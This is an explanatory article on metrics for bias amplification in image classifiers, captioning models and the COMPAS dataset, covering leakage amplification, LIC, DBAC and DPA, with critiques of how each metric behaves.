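Balancing made gender harder to guess from the COCO model's predictions, reducing model leakage from 70.46% to 63.22%. Amplification stayed the same because leakage from the damaged labels fell by a similar amount. The change is progress for anyone concerned with how much a model's outputs reveal, but not with how much leakage the model adds beyond that in its training labels. On imSitu, model leakage fell by only about two points.

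The balanced COCO set was also much smaller, at 6,156 images, which helps to explain the lower F1 score. Separating the effects of balance and size would require training a model on an unbalanced set of 6,156 images.

### Clues that nobody labelled

Wang and colleagues suggest that the models rely on features that nobody can balance because the datasets do not label them. In their example, a dataset has equal numbers of men and women cooking, and the cooking scenes often include unlabeled children. A model could learn to treat children as a sign of cooking. If children appear with women more often than with men across the whole dataset, the model will then predict cooking too often for women.

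*Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (Meister, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) provides good evidence that photographs contain many such clues. Meister and colleagues trained classifiers to predict gender from altered COCO images. With a rectangle covering the person, their classifier still reached an AUC of 70.8%, where chance is 50%. Another classifier, given only the average amounts of red, green and blue in each image, reached 58.0%. They think this is because many photographs of men show grassy sports fields, while many photographs of women are close-ups. The clues partly carry over to other datasets. A classifier trained on COCO images with the person covered reached 60.7% on OpenImages.

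Meister and colleagues point out that the presence of a clue does not prove that a model trained for another task uses it. Wang and colleagues offer more direct evidence from models that saw images with the people blacked out. Hiding faces lowered amplification on COCO only from 9.93 to 9.29 points. Hiding each person behind a rectangle lowered it to 5.29 points, so about half of the amplification remained even when the person was not visible. The rectangles may account for some of this remainder, because Meister and colleagues could predict gender from the rectangles' size and position alone with an AUC of 58.0%. The drop to 5.29 points suggests that models also use people's appearance, though the rectangles hid nearby objects too and cut the F1 score to 41.81%.

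Combinations of labels are another possible source of leakage. Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, note that a dataset can be balanced for dogs, pizzas and couches separately while the three together still appear mostly with men. But the attacker on the true labels was given all of an image's labels at once and could have used such combinations. Its accuracy of 53.15% suggests that they contributed little in balanced COCO, unless the attacker failed to learn them.

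### Removing gender by adversarial training

Since they could not balance features without labels, Wang and colleagues tried to make the network discard information about gender. They added a *critic*, a second classifier that tries to guess gender from the network's internal representation. The critic learns to reduce its own error, while the recognition network learns to minimise

(error on objects or actions) − w × (critic's error)

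The weight w sets how much recognition performance the network gives up to make the critic less accurate. Elazar and Goldberg earlier used the same approach on tweets and found that a critic's failure does not prove the information is gone. Wang and colleagues measured the remaining leakage with separate attackers trained on the final outputs.

The critic worked best on the network's last convolutional layer, just before the final classification. It cut amplification there from 9.93 to 4.57 points on COCO and from 20.47 to 6.63 on imSitu. The F1 score fell by 1.21 points on COCO and 2.26 on imSitu. Blacking people out with rectangles lowered F1 by almost 12 points on COCO and left more amplification. Adding random noise to the representation also gave a worse trade-off.

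Combining the critic with balanced data reduced amplification further, to 2.51 points on COCO and 4.64 on imSitu. The critic lowered F1 more here, by 3.91 points on COCO and 3.57 on imSitu, in addition to the loss from balancing.

These attackers received only the final outputs, so their results do not show how much information about gender remained inside the network. When Meister and colleagues applied a version of the method that masks parts of the image, 76.8% of the pixels it removed belonged to the background rather than to the person, and some of those pixels may have been useful for recognising objects.

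Adversarial training also reduced amplification in later networks, but with a larger drop in performance. Hirota and colleagues tested ResNet-50 and the more accurate ConvNeXt-B on COCO. They weighted each correct guess by the attacker's confidence, so their figures are not directly comparable with those from 2019. Amplification was 13.4 points for ResNet-50 and 18.2 for ConvNeXt-B. Balancing the data by removing images left it at 12.2 and 18.2, while adversarial training cut it to 3.3 and 4.7. Adversarial training also lowered mean average precision, a measure of how well a model ranks images for each object, by 3.1 points for ResNet-50 and 6.7 for ConvNeXt-B.

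### Subtracting one lower bound from another

Both leakage figures are lower bounds, so the difference between them could be too large or too small. Wang and colleagues tested how much the choice of attacker mattered by varying its design and training data. On the full COCO data, model leakage ranged from 68.5% for an attacker trained on a quarter of the data to 71.0% for one with two layers, compared with 70.46% for their standard four-layer attacker.

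This shows that the estimate is stable, but a group of similar attackers could all miss the same pattern. The check also covered only attackers on the model's outputs, and amplification depends just as much on the attacker that reads the labels. Suppose the attacker on the outputs falls short of the best possible score by s_M, and the attacker on the damaged labels falls short by s_D. Then

true amplification = Δ + s_M − s_D

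The reported amplification is too high if the attacker that infers gender from the labels is weaker than the one that infers it from the model's predictions. *Conditional Mutual Information Neural Estimator* (Molavipour, Bassi and Skoglund, 2019) describes the same problem for estimates of mutual information.

There would be no real amplification on COCO only if s_D exceeded s_M by at least the measured 9.93 points. The damaged labels would then have to leak at least 70.46%, more than the attacker could extract even from the undamaged labels, which seems unlikely. The result on the balanced data is less certain, because the attacker had to find faint patterns across dozens of labels with far fewer images to learn from. To guarantee a minimum amplification, an auditor would need an upper bound on what the labels leak.

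### Scores compared with yes-or-no labels

The two attackers also received different kinds of input. One received the labels, as a yes or no for each object or action. The other received the model's *logits*, the raw scores that a network computes before turning them into probabilities or decisions. A logit indicates the strength of a prediction as well as the answer.

This difference alone can produce amplification. For example, a model might correctly decide whether each photograph contains a handbag. Its F1 score would be 1, so no labels would need flipping. But among photographs without a handbag, it might give an average score of −1 to those of women and −3 to those of men. An attacker who sees the scores can use that gap to infer gender, so measured amplification may be positive even though the model made no mistakes. If the attacker saw only the decisions, amplification would be zero.

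One reason to use scores is that turning them into decisions requires a threshold, and the choice of threshold can change the result. Wang and Russakovsky (2021; a different Wang) showed this in *Directional Bias Amplification*, using the older counting measure on COCO. When they adjusted the threshold for predicting "man" so that the model predicted men at the rate they occurred, measured amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Scores also matter if a system uses them to rank images. But if people see only the model's decisions, the fair comparison is between those decisions and the labels.

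The 2019 figures do not show how much of the amplification in balanced data would remain in such a comparison. A retest in *DPA* (Tokas, Nair and Kerner, 2024) found leakage amplification close to zero on a balanced COCO set of the same size, but it used different networks and only 12 objects.

### Random flips compared with real mistakes

Accuracy matching treats random flips as the mistakes an unbiased model would make. Real models tend to confuse things that look alike, and these may have similar associations with gender. A model that mistakes skis for a snowboard loses accuracy, but its predictions may reveal just as much about the gender of the person in the picture.

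Suppose a dataset has four equally common actions. Men perform 80% of the first two and women perform 80% of the other two, so the labels leak 80%. A model always recognises which pair an action belongs to but picks between the two at random, without regard to gender. It is right half the time, and its outputs still leak 80%. To match its accuracy, an analyst replaces half of the true labels with one of the other three actions at random. Two thirds of the labels then remain in the correct pair, and leakage falls to

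2/3 × 80% + 1/3 × 20% = 60%

The model appears to amplify leakage by 20 points, although gender played no part in its mistakes.

This could explain some of the amplification on the full imSitu dataset, which has more than 200 actions, many of them similar. It can't explain much of the amplification on the balanced data, because the labels there leaked so little that damaging them changed the result by only 0.30 points on COCO and 0.79 on imSitu.

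## Gender and skin tone leakage in image captions

The older way to measure bias in model-generated image captions was to count how often "man" or "woman" appeared with an object such as a ball. Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025), in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, point out that this method counts "He has a ball" and "He does not have a ball" the same way.

They also tested the problem on human-written captions from COCO. They chose captions about beds, frisbees and umbrellas, with 50 about men and 50 about women for each object, so gender could be guessed from the verbs but not from the objects. In the mildest version, 30 of the male captions about beds used a form of "lay" and 20 used a form of "sit", while the female captions had the reverse. In the strongest version, the split was 45 to 5. Guessing gender from the verb alone would be right 60% of the time in the mildest version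 and 90% in the strongest. Two measures that used only gender and object labels showed no bias in any version. The score from an attacker that read the captions, with gender words removed, rose from 0.64 in the mildest version to 0.89 in the strongest.

### How LIC works

*Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning* (Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia, 2022) extends the attacker method from object labels to whole captions. Its metric, *LIC* (leakage for image captioning), compares how much human captions and a model's captions reveal about the people in the same photographs.

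The analyst first masks every word on a list of gendered terms, because an attacker that could read "woman" would not have to infer the gender. In *ImageCaptioner2*, Bakr, Sun and colleagues (2023) give an example in which "A man sitting in front of his laptop computer" becomes "A BLANK sitting in front of BLANK laptop computer". If an attacker still guesses "man", it must be using the rest of the sentence, perhaps the word "laptop".

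People use more varied words than captioning models do, which gives an attacker extra clues. In *vocabulary alignment*, the analyst removes this advantage by substituting the same "unknown" token for every word in the human captions that the model never uses.

Next, a *sentence encoder* turns each caption into a list of numbers, and a classifier, called the attacker, learns to predict gender from them. The encoder can be an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word, or BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text. The analyst trains one attacker, f, on the human captions and another, f′, on the captioning model's captions.

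Let yᵢ be the processed human caption for image i, ŷᵢ the processed model caption, and Aᵢ the person's gender. Let s and s′ be the probabilities that the two attackers give to the correct gender. Then

LIC_D = (1/n) Σ s(yᵢ) × 1[f(yᵢ) = Aᵢ]

LIC_M = (1/n) Σ s′(ŷᵢ) × 1[f′(ŷᵢ) = Aᵢ]

LIC = LIC_M − LIC_D

These are the leakage formulas for object labels, except that each correct guess is weighted by its confidence. A correct guess made with 90% confidence adds 0.9 to the sum, one made with 55% confidence adds 0.55, and a wrong guess adds nothing.

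The confidence weight makes the score sensitive to overconfidence. Suppose the captions contain no information about gender and the two groups are equal in size. An attacker that gives each gender a probability of 50% is right half the time and scores 0.25. An attacker that gives every guess a probability of 90% is also right half the time but scores 0.45. LIC can therefore be positive when the two sets of captions leak equally, if the attacker on the model's captions is more overconfident.

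### Scores for nine models

The COCO validation images with gender labels show 7,466 men and 3,314 women. Those with skin tone labels show 9,873 people with lighter skin and 1,096 with darker skin. Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia used equal numbers from each group, which left at most 6,628 images for gender and 2,192 for skin tone. They kept 220 of the skin tone images for testing.

They scored nine captioning models, from NIC (2015) to OSCAR (2020). The table gives LIC in percentage points, as Bakr and colleagues list it. The last column is the share of captions that name the wrong gender.

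| Model | Gender, LSTM | Gender, BERT | Skin tone, LSTM | Skin tone, BERT | Gender errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | 3.7 | −0.8 | 5.7 | −0.3 | 14.3 |
| SAT | 5.1 | 0.3 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 7.3 |
| FC | 8.6 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 3.6 | 10.1 |
| Att2in | 7.6 | 1.1 | 8.6 | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| UpDn | 9.0 | 4.7 | 7.8 | 7.1 | 3.7 |
| Transformer | 8.7 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| OSCAR | 9.2 | 4.9 | 5.9 | 5.5 | 1.4 |
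| NIC+ | 7.2 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 7.1 | 12.9 |
| NIC+Equalizer | 11.8 | 7.3 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 7.7 |

With the LSTM encoder, every model amplified both gender and skin tone leakage. Two teams repeated the experiments with the original code. *Reproducibility Study of "Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning"* (Baratov, Yüksel and colleagues, 2023) reported results close to the original, and *RELIC* (van Raaphorst, Gonzalez and colleagues) found the same trends. When Baratov and colleagues extended the test to age, only some models amplified leakage.

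A captioning model can have a low LIC score and still make many gender errors. NIC has the lowest gender score and the most gender errors, while OSCAR has the fewest errors and the second-highest score. Wang and colleagues matched the accuracy of human object labels to the model's, but LIC has no equivalent step for captions. NIC may therefore leak less partly because its captions describe the photographs less well.

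### Why fewer gender errors came with more leakage

In 2018 Hendricks and colleagues designed the Equalizer, which trains captioning models to choose gender words by looking at the person instead of guessing from the surroundings. Adding it to NIC+ cut gender errors from 12.9% to 7.7%, but LIC rose from 7.2 to 11.8 points, the highest of the nine models. LIC measured with BERT rose by a similar amount, from 1.8 to 7.3.

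Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia attribute this to the method's focus on the gender word alone. A captioning model writes one word at a time, and each word influences those that follow. Suppose a model used to call everyone at a desk a "man" and then mention a laptop. After the correction, it writes "woman" for the women, but may then mention a smile instead of a laptop. The rest of the caption now differs more between men and women than before, which helps an attacker guess gender even when the gender words are masked.

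This is the best-supported comparison between models. It holds with both encoders and in the replication by Baratov and colleagues, and Bakr and colleagues also found an increase with their own metric. It applies only to gender, since the skin tone scores of NIC+ and NIC+Equalizer differ little.

### Word lists, rare words and small samples

LIC depends on a complete list of masked words. If the list omitted "bride", for example, an attacker could use that word to identify women, and the score would count a plain statement of gender as a hidden association. Vocabulary alignment removes such a word from the human captions if the model never uses it, so the most important omissions are words the model does use. Skin tone is harder to mask because "black" can describe a person or a dog.

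Whether a caption contains a blank can also leak information about gender. The word "man" is replaced with a blank, but "person" is left in place. If a model writes "person" more often for one gender than for the other, the attacker can use the absence of a blank to help infer gender.

Vocabulary alignment removes real information along with the unfair advantage. Nair and colleagues give the example of two human captions, one about someone changing a tire and the other about someone changing a diaper. If the model never uses either noun, alignment makes the captions identical and removes a strong clue to gender. They instead replaced each missing word with the closest word in the model's vocabulary, such as "wheel" for "tire". Average leakage from human captions then rose from 66.9% to between 69.7% and 71.1%, depending on how they measured closeness. LIC subtracts this leakage, so the original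 alignment overstated amplification by 3 to 4 points in their data. That is a large correction to scores between 3.7 and 11.8, though Nair and colleagues warn that the tools for finding similar words have their own biases.

The skin tone scores also come from few photographs. An accuracy near 50% measured on 220 images has a 95% margin of error of about 6.6 points, and the skin tone scores with the LSTM range from 4.5 to 8.6. Some of the error cancels because LIC compares two captions of the same photographs. But the nine models also share those photographs, so their positive scores are not independent evidence of leakage. The data can't support a ranking of the models by skin tone leakage.

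### Rankings that change with the encoder

The attacker includes an encoder, and changing it can change how the captioning models rank. Bakr and colleagues note that UpDn scores slightly worse than the Transformer when the encoder is an LSTM (9.0 against 8.7) but better when it is BERT (4.7 against 5.9). NIC appears to amplify gender leakage when measured with one encoder and reduce it when measured with the other.

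Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia called LIC robust because the LSTM and BERT encoders rank the same models best and worst for gender. The two encoders' gender scores are also highly correlated (0.92). For skin tone, the correlation is only 0.50, and both the best and worst models differ between encoders. The attribute with the higher average amplification also depends on the encoder. With the LSTM it is gender (7.9 points against 6.8 for skin tone), and with BERT it is skin tone (4.8 against 3.1 for gender).

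Bakr and colleagues proposed a replacement, ImageCaptioner2, that uses a captioning model as the attacker. They give it the photograph with the person covered, the masked caption, and the words "Therefore, the gender is". The score is the average probability that the attacker assigns to the correct answer, whether or not its best guess is right. An attacker that has learned nothing averages 50% on balanced data, however confident its guesses are. As with LIC, the analyst subtracts the score for human captions from the score for model-generated captions.

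All nine models amplified gender leakage according to both attackers' scores, which had a correlation of 0.97. The models' rankings still differed between attackers, and NIC+Equalizer had the fifth-lowest score with one and the highest with the other.

The scoring rule mattered as much as the attacker. Bakr and colleagues applied three rules to the same trained attackers. All nine models amplified gender leakage, by 1.6 to 6.6 points when scored by average probability and by 0.3 to 3.1 points under LIC's rule. When scored by plain accuracy, eight of the nine leaked about half a point less than the human captions. The attackers were more confident on the models' captions but almost never more accurate. An auditor who wants to know how many people's gender a reader could guess would conclude from this experiment that the models added almost no leakage.

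To check the metrics against human judgement, Bakr and colleagues generated 1,000 images of people whose gender was not visible. The nine models captioned the images, and people judged whether the captions indicated a gender. ImageCaptioner2 had a correlation of 0.80 with these judgements, compared with 0.54 for LIC. With only nine models, the 95% intervals are about 0.29 to 0.96 and −0.19 to 0.89, so the advantage is uncertain. The human test also rewards a model for writing "person" when the gender isn't visible, which is a different skill from avoiding associations in the rest of the sentence.

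Nair and colleagues object that ImageCaptioner2 mixes leakage from the caption with leakage from the photograph, because the background reveals gender even when the person is covered, as Meister and colleagues showed. Both captions are paired with the same photograph, so the subtraction cancels some of the photograph's leakage. But if the background already reveals gender, a biased caption adds little information, and the metric will understate amplification.

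### Gender to objects, or objects to gender

If a model writes too many captions about women with knives, it may be adding knives to captions for images of women or writing "woman" in captions for images of knives. LIC can't distinguish these two errors. Nair and colleagues argue that the first calls for adding training images of women with other objects, and the second for adding images of men with knives. Wang and Russakovsky had already separated these two kinds of error for classifiers.

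The metric that Nair and colleagues propose for captions is *DBAC* (directional bias amplification in captioning). To measure the effect of gender on objects, they mask the gender words and train an attacker to guess gender, as in LIC. They then multiply the attacker's performance, Q, by a ratio of frequencies:

ω = Q × P(T) / P(A)

Here P(T) is how often the object appears in the captions and P(A) is how common the gender is. The ratio comes from Bayes' theorem, which converts the probability of a gender given a caption into the probability of a caption given a gender. Nair and colleagues can't compute the probability of a whole sentence, so they use that of the object it mentions. For the other direction, they mask the objects, train an attacker to guess them, and invert the ratio. With ω_M for the model's captions and ω_H for the human ones, the score is

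DBAC = (ω_M − ω_H) / (ω_M + ω_H)

DBAC runs from −1 to 1, and a positive score means amplification. Dividing by the sum makes the score less sensitive to the attacker. For example, if a weaker encoder cuts both values of ω by a third, DBAC does not change.

Across six encoders trained on COCO captions, DBAC's gender scores varied 84% less than LIC's, relative to their averages. This comparison puts LIC at a disadvantage because its scores were often close to zero, where any variation is large relative to the average. The signs are easier to interpret. LIC's gender score changed sign at least once for all 13 models tested, though sometimes by a tiny amount, while DBAC's never did. But when Nair and colleagues switched to four encoders already trained on other text, DBAC's sign reversed for six of the 13 models for gender and one for race, so their conclusion that users can choose any encoder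 is too strong.

LIC's scores in this study are also hard to compare with those from 2022. Nair and colleagues used all 10,780 images with gender labels, 69% of which show men, rather than a balanced set. An attacker can do fairly well on such data by always predicting "man", whether the captions come from humans or a model, which pushes the difference between its scores on the two towards zero.

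Researchers tested direction by covering more and more of each person and captioning the images with BLIP, a 2022 model. As the covering grew, BLIP relied more on the surroundings to choose a gender word. DBAC's score for the effect of objects on gender rose from 0.10 to 0.33, and the equivalent score for race rose from 0.16 to 0.31. LIC showed no such rise, which is expected because it masks the gender word and so can't measure how the model chose it. The paper's tables list BLIP's starting score for gender as 0.10 in one place and −0.10 in another.

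All 13 models scored below zero for the effect of gender on objects, from −0.09 to −0.76, but eight scored above zero for the effect of objects on gender. Nair and colleagues conclude that the models became fairer at choosing objects for a given gender, while most became less fair at choosing a gender for given objects.

The frequency ratio makes the first half of that conclusion doubtful. Suppose guitars appear in 2% of human captions and 1% of a model's captions, and the attackers do equally well on both. DBAC is then (1 − 2)/(1 + 2) = −0.33, although the link between guitars and gender is equally strong in both sets of captions. A model that mentions fewer objects will therefore seem fairer. This could explain some of the negative scores, particularly for the three models that were not trained on COCO captions and may describe images in a different style.

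DBAC's results for the Equalizer fit the earlier explanation of its high LIC score. The effect of objects on gender was slightly lower than for plain NIC (0.26 versus 0.27), while the effect of gender on objects was higher (−0.09 versus −0.44). NIC+ would have been a closer comparison, but it was not among the 13 models.

### Training on generated images

LIC has remained in use despite these faults, for example in *From Global to Local* (2025), a study of how bias in the image-and-text model CLIP carries over to captioning. In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) used LIC to test the common worry that training on synthetic images could make future models more biased. Image generators reproduce stereotypes, and their output ends up on the internet, where developers collect training data.

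Chen and colleagues replaced a growing share of COCO's training photographs with images from Stable Diffusion, using each photograph's human-written caption as the prompt. They trained two captioning models, ClipCap and a Transformer, on each mixture and tested them on real photographs.

| Share of generated images | ClipCap, gender | ClipCap, skin tone | Transformer, gender | Transformer, skin tone |
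|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.6 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 1.9 | 7.6 | 1.6 |
| 40% | 5.1 | 1.6 | 6.1 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 3.9 | 1.6 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| 100% | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Gender leakage did not rise or fall steadily as the share of generated images grew. The Transformer's score doubled when a fifth of the images were generated, then fell below its starting point when all of them were. Some of that fall may reflect worse captions, since both models' caption quality also dropped sharply when all the images were generated.

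Only ClipCap's skin tone score ended clearly higher, rising from 1.1 to 3.1 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that Stable Diffusion exaggerated links between skin tone and setting that COCO already contained. But a two-point rise is well within the sampling error for the original test set of 220 images, so this is weak evidence of amplification.

Chen and colleagues offer two reasons why bias did not grow consistently. COCO was already so unbalanced that the generated images may have added little, and Stable Diffusion often blurred faces, which could have kept the models from learning about gender or age. They warn that the second reason may not apply to later generators. The experiment also used only human-written training captions. Developers who collect data from the internet may also collect machine-written captions, which could pass on the associations that LIC measures directly.

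## Directional predictability amplification, tested on race in COMPAS and gender in images

The caption metric DBAC scores the effect of gender on objects separately from the effect of objects on gender, a distinction Wang and Russakovsky drew earlier for classifiers. Their example is a network that uses a photograph to predict both a person's gender and whether the person is painting. If the network predicts painting too often for women, the protected attribute has influenced the task prediction (A→Y). If it predicts "woman" too often for people who are painting, the task has influenced the attribute prediction (Y→A). The arrows show which prediction is wrong and do not imply causation.

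Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024) proposed *directional predictability amplification* (DPA) in *Making Bias Amplification in Balanced Datasets Directional and Interpretable*. DPA measures bias amplification in each direction separately, including in data where every group appears equally often with every label. They published a revised version of the paper in 2025.

### Why the direction matters

COCO's labels show men in 70% of the photographs that contain both a person and a keyboard. In one network's predictions, the figure was 83%. Zhao and colleagues' 2017 counting measure treats this increase as amplification, but the network could have produced it by predicting keyboards that weren't there in images of men or by labelling women at keyboards as men.

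Wang and Russakovsky checked each prediction against the true value of the other variable. The network predicted a keyboard in 0.20% of the images of men, though 0.32% had one. Among the images that contained a keyboard, it predicted "man" for 78%, though only 70% showed men. The bias amplification therefore came from the gender predictions, so work on the object detector would not have helped.

They also trained networks on COCO images with the people increasingly hidden, and averaged the scores over five runs.

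| Measure | Original images | Noisy mask over person | Full mask over person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 counting measure | 0.0101 | 0.0141 | 0.0193 |
| A→Y | 0.0009 | −0.0042 | −0.0051 |
| Y→A | 0.0267 | 0.0425 | 0.0491 |

The 2017 measure suggests that hiding people makes bias worse. The two directional scores show why: with less of the person visible, gender has less influence on which objects the network predicts, but the network has to rely more on objects to guess gender. The difference between the two kinds of mask is within the margin of error.

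Wang and Russakovsky point out that few applications need to predict gender, and that not predicting it eliminates Y→A amplification. A→Y amplification can still remain, and an auditor needs gender labels to find it.

### Counting in balanced data

The directional measure in that table, BA→, starts by marking every pair of group and label that occurs together more often than it would if the two were independent:

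P(A = a, Y = y) > P(A = a) × P(Y = y)

For the direction A→Y, it then computes the change in how common the label is within the group:

Δ = P(Ŷ = y | A = a) − P(Y = y | A = a)

For Y→A, it computes the change in how common the group is among cases with the label, where Â is the model's prediction of the attribute:

Δ = P(Â = a | Y = y) − P(A = a | Y = y)

BA→ adds Δ for the marked pairs, subtracts it for the others, and divides by the number of pairs.

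Suppose a dataset has 40 photographs, 20 of women and 20 of men, and half of each group are painting. A model predicts painting for 15 of the women and 5 of the men, which creates a strong association between gender and painting. No pair of gender and activity occurred in the data more often than it would under independence, so BA→ marks none of them and subtracts all four changes in share. The changes are +0.25 for women painting, −0.25 for women not painting, −0.25 for men painting and +0.25 for men not painting. The total is zero, as it would be for any predictions, because the shares within each group always add up to one.

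The 2017 measure counts only groups that make up more than an equal share of the people with a label. Balanced data has no such groups, so the measure gives zero.

This affects how to read studies that use BA→. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) created two artificial groups of images by inverting some of them. They inverted a share 1/2 − ε of the images in one class and 1/2 + ε of those in the other, so at ε = 0.2 they inverted 30% of the first class and 70% of the second. Their networks amplified the association at intermediate values of ε but showed no amplification at ε = 0. At ε = 0, BA→ would have averaged about zero whatever the networks had learned. The result is probably still right, because Hall and colleagues chose which images to invert at random and so left no hidden clue to the group. Ordinary photographs contain many such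 clues, as the earlier image experiments showed.

In the study's experiments on partly biased data, A→Y amplification occurred mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the class, plausibly because the network could then use the group as a shortcut. Very small and very large networks amplified the bias more than medium-sized ones. Minimising amplification also required stronger regularisation (a penalty that keeps a network's parameters small) than maximising accuracy did, so a developer may have to trade some accuracy for lower amplification.

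A third counting measure, Multi→, does detect changes in balanced data. Dora Zhao and colleagues published it in 2023 to handle combinations of attributes. However, it uses the absolute value of each change, and Tokas and colleagues object that this makes a reduction in bias look like an increase.

### The four attackers of DPA

DPA replaces the counts with attackers. Two of them measure the direction A→Y. Both see only the protected attribute, and one guesses the true label while the other guesses the model's prediction:

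Ψ_D(A→Y) = Q(f₁(A), Y)

Ψ_M(A→Y) = Q(f₂(A), Ŷ)

Q is the *quality function*, a score such as accuracy that rises as the guesses improve. The other two attackers measure Y→A. Both see only the true label, and one guesses the true attribute while the other guesses the model's prediction of it:

Ψ_D(Y→A) = Q(f₃(Y), A)

Ψ_M(Y→A) = Q(f₄(Y), Â)

In each direction, the score is the difference between the two results divided by their sum:

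DPA = (Ψ_M − Ψ_D) / (Ψ_M + Ψ_D)

In the painting example, the best guess from gender is right for 50% of the true labels and 75% of the model's predictions. With accuracy as the quality function, DPA for A→Y is (0.75 − 0.50)/(0.75 + 0.50) = 0.20, whereas BA→ was zero.

DPA uses the same accuracy matching as leakage amplification and applies it to the true values that the attackers guess. The Python library bias_amplification implements DPA. It tests the attackers on held-out data and reports the average and standard deviation over several runs.

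The A→Y attackers start from a person's group and the Y→A attackers start from the true label, so neither direction measures leakage in the usual sense of guessing a person's group from a model's output. Unlike leakage amplification, the Y→A direction also requires a model that predicts the protected attribute. Tokas and colleagues criticise leakage amplification for not separating the directions, but its attackers guess people's true gender from the task predictions alone, so it can't detect errors in a model's gender predictions.

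### Relative change

Tokas and colleagues compare a slightly biased dataset, with a leakage of 0.55, to a heavily biased one, with a leakage of 0.90. A model trained on each raises the figure by 0.05, so leakage amplification is 0.05 in both cases. The formula for DPA treats the first increase as larger:

(0.60 − 0.55) / (0.60 + 0.55) = 0.043

(0.95 − 0.90) / (0.95 + 0.90) = 0.027

In the 2025 version of the example, bias in the first dataset rises from 0 to 0.05. The formula gives 0.05/0.05 = 1, the highest possible score, compared with 0.027 for the second dataset. Any increase from zero, however small, would also score 1.

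A relative measure is useful for finding new bias in data that had almost none. It is less suitable for judging how many people a bias affects, since an attacker guesses correctly for five more people in every hundred in both of the 2024 cases. A third option is to compare the attacker's error rates. The error rate falls from 45% to 40% in the first dataset but halves from 10% to 5% in the second, so by this measure the increase in predictability is much larger in the second.

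### A scale that stops at one third

Tokas and colleagues present DPA's fixed range, from −1 to 1, as an advantage over leakage amplification. They require a quality function for which zero means no bias, and they treat accuracy as such a function. But with two equally common groups, an attacker with no information about the group has an accuracy of about 0.5, not zero. An accuracy of zero would mean that every guess was wrong, and reversing the guesses would give a perfect score.

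A competent attacker's accuracy therefore lies between 0.5 and 1, and the highest possible DPA is

(1 − 0.5) / (1 + 0.5) = 1/3

The lowest possible score is −1/3, apart from small sampling errors. If the model in the painting example had predicted painting for every woman and no man, it would still score only 0.33. A reader who assumed the maximum was 1 would underestimate the bias. The limit rises when there are more than two outcomes, because blind guesses are then right less often.

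Other quality functions can use the whole range but give different scores for the same predictions. For one of their tests, Tokas and colleagues used the inverse of the root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical size of an attacker's mistakes. In the painting example, the best attacker would give the likelier prediction a probability of 0.75, so its error would be 0.433, compared with 0.5 on the true labels. The inverses are 2.31 and 2, and DPA falls from 0.20 to 0.07. DPA therefore depends on the quality function, which is also Tokas and colleagues' objection to leakage amplification. Scores are comparable only if they use the same function, and bias_amplification lets users choose between accuracy and scores based on two kinds of error.

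### Race and re-arrest in COMPAS

The COMPAS dataset describes people who have been arrested and is named after a tool that scores their risk of reoffending. Tokas and colleagues kept 5,278 records of Caucasian and African American people. The task label is whether the person was arrested again within two years. They trained a decision tree to predict both race and re-arrest from a person's age, number of prior offences and three counts of juvenile offences. They then repeated the experiment on a balanced set with 874 people in each combination of race and outcome.

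The table shows how the metrics scored the tree's predictions.

| Metric | Unbalanced, Y→A | Unbalanced, A→Y | Balanced, Y→A | Balanced, A→Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA→ | −0.078 | −0.038 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Multi→ | 0.078 | 0.038 | 0.066 | 0.099 |
| DPA | 0.063 | −0.004 | 0.061 | 0.100 |

In the balanced data, half of each group had been re-arrested. The tree predicted re-arrest for 603 of the 1,748 Caucasians (34.5%) and 800 of the 1,748 African Americans (45.8%). BA→ misses this 11-point gap, while DPA is clearly positive, so the experiment shows that DPA can detect bias that BA→ can't.

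Its size is harder to interpret. The tree predicted "not re-arrested" for most people of both races, so the most accurate attacker guesses that for everyone and is right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the true labels. An attacker who didn't know anyone's race would do equally well. An accuracy-based DPA would have been the same even if the tree had predicted re-arrest for exactly 40% of each group, with no racial gap. Scoring the attackers by balanced accuracy would avoid this problem. It gives a DPA of about 0.055 from the counts, and would give zero if the prediction rates were equal for the two races.

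In the unbalanced data, one directional metric indicates that re-arrest had more influence on the prediction of race, and the other indicates that it had less. The counts below show what changed.

| | True race: Caucasian | True race: African American | Predicted: Caucasian | Predicted: African American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not re-arrested | 1,229 | 1,402 | 1,056 | 1,575 |
| Re-arrested | 874 | 1,773 | 1,115 | 1,532 |

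Tokas and colleagues defend the positive score with accuracy matching. The tree was right about race for about 69% of people, so a fair baseline has about 31% of the true race labels flipped, which makes race less predictable. They argue that the negative score from BA→ reflects the model's errors rather than a reduction in bias.

The counts do not support that defence. African Americans make up 53% of the people who were not re-arrested and 67% of those who were, a gap of 14 points. They make up 60% of the people the tree predicts will not be re-arrested and 58% of those it predicts will be, so the gap shrinks to 2 points and reverses. Flipping 31% of the labels at random would have left a gap of about 5 points in the original direction, so random errors alone do not explain the change.

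DPA is positive because the tree predicted "African American" for 59% of people overall. An attacker who always guesses "African American" is therefore right 59% of the time about the tree's predictions, but only about 54% of the time about the flipped labels. With balanced accuracy, the score would be about −0.015, indicating, as BA→ does, that the association became weaker.

DPA also combines all pairs into one number for each direction. Among people who were not re-arrested, the difference between the numbers of African Americans and Caucasians grew from 173 in the data to 519 in the predictions. Among those who were re-arrested, it shrank from 899 to 417. Tokas and colleagues acknowledge that such opposite effects can cancel out. The counting metric bias_amplification makes them easier to find because it returns a score for every pair as well as the total.

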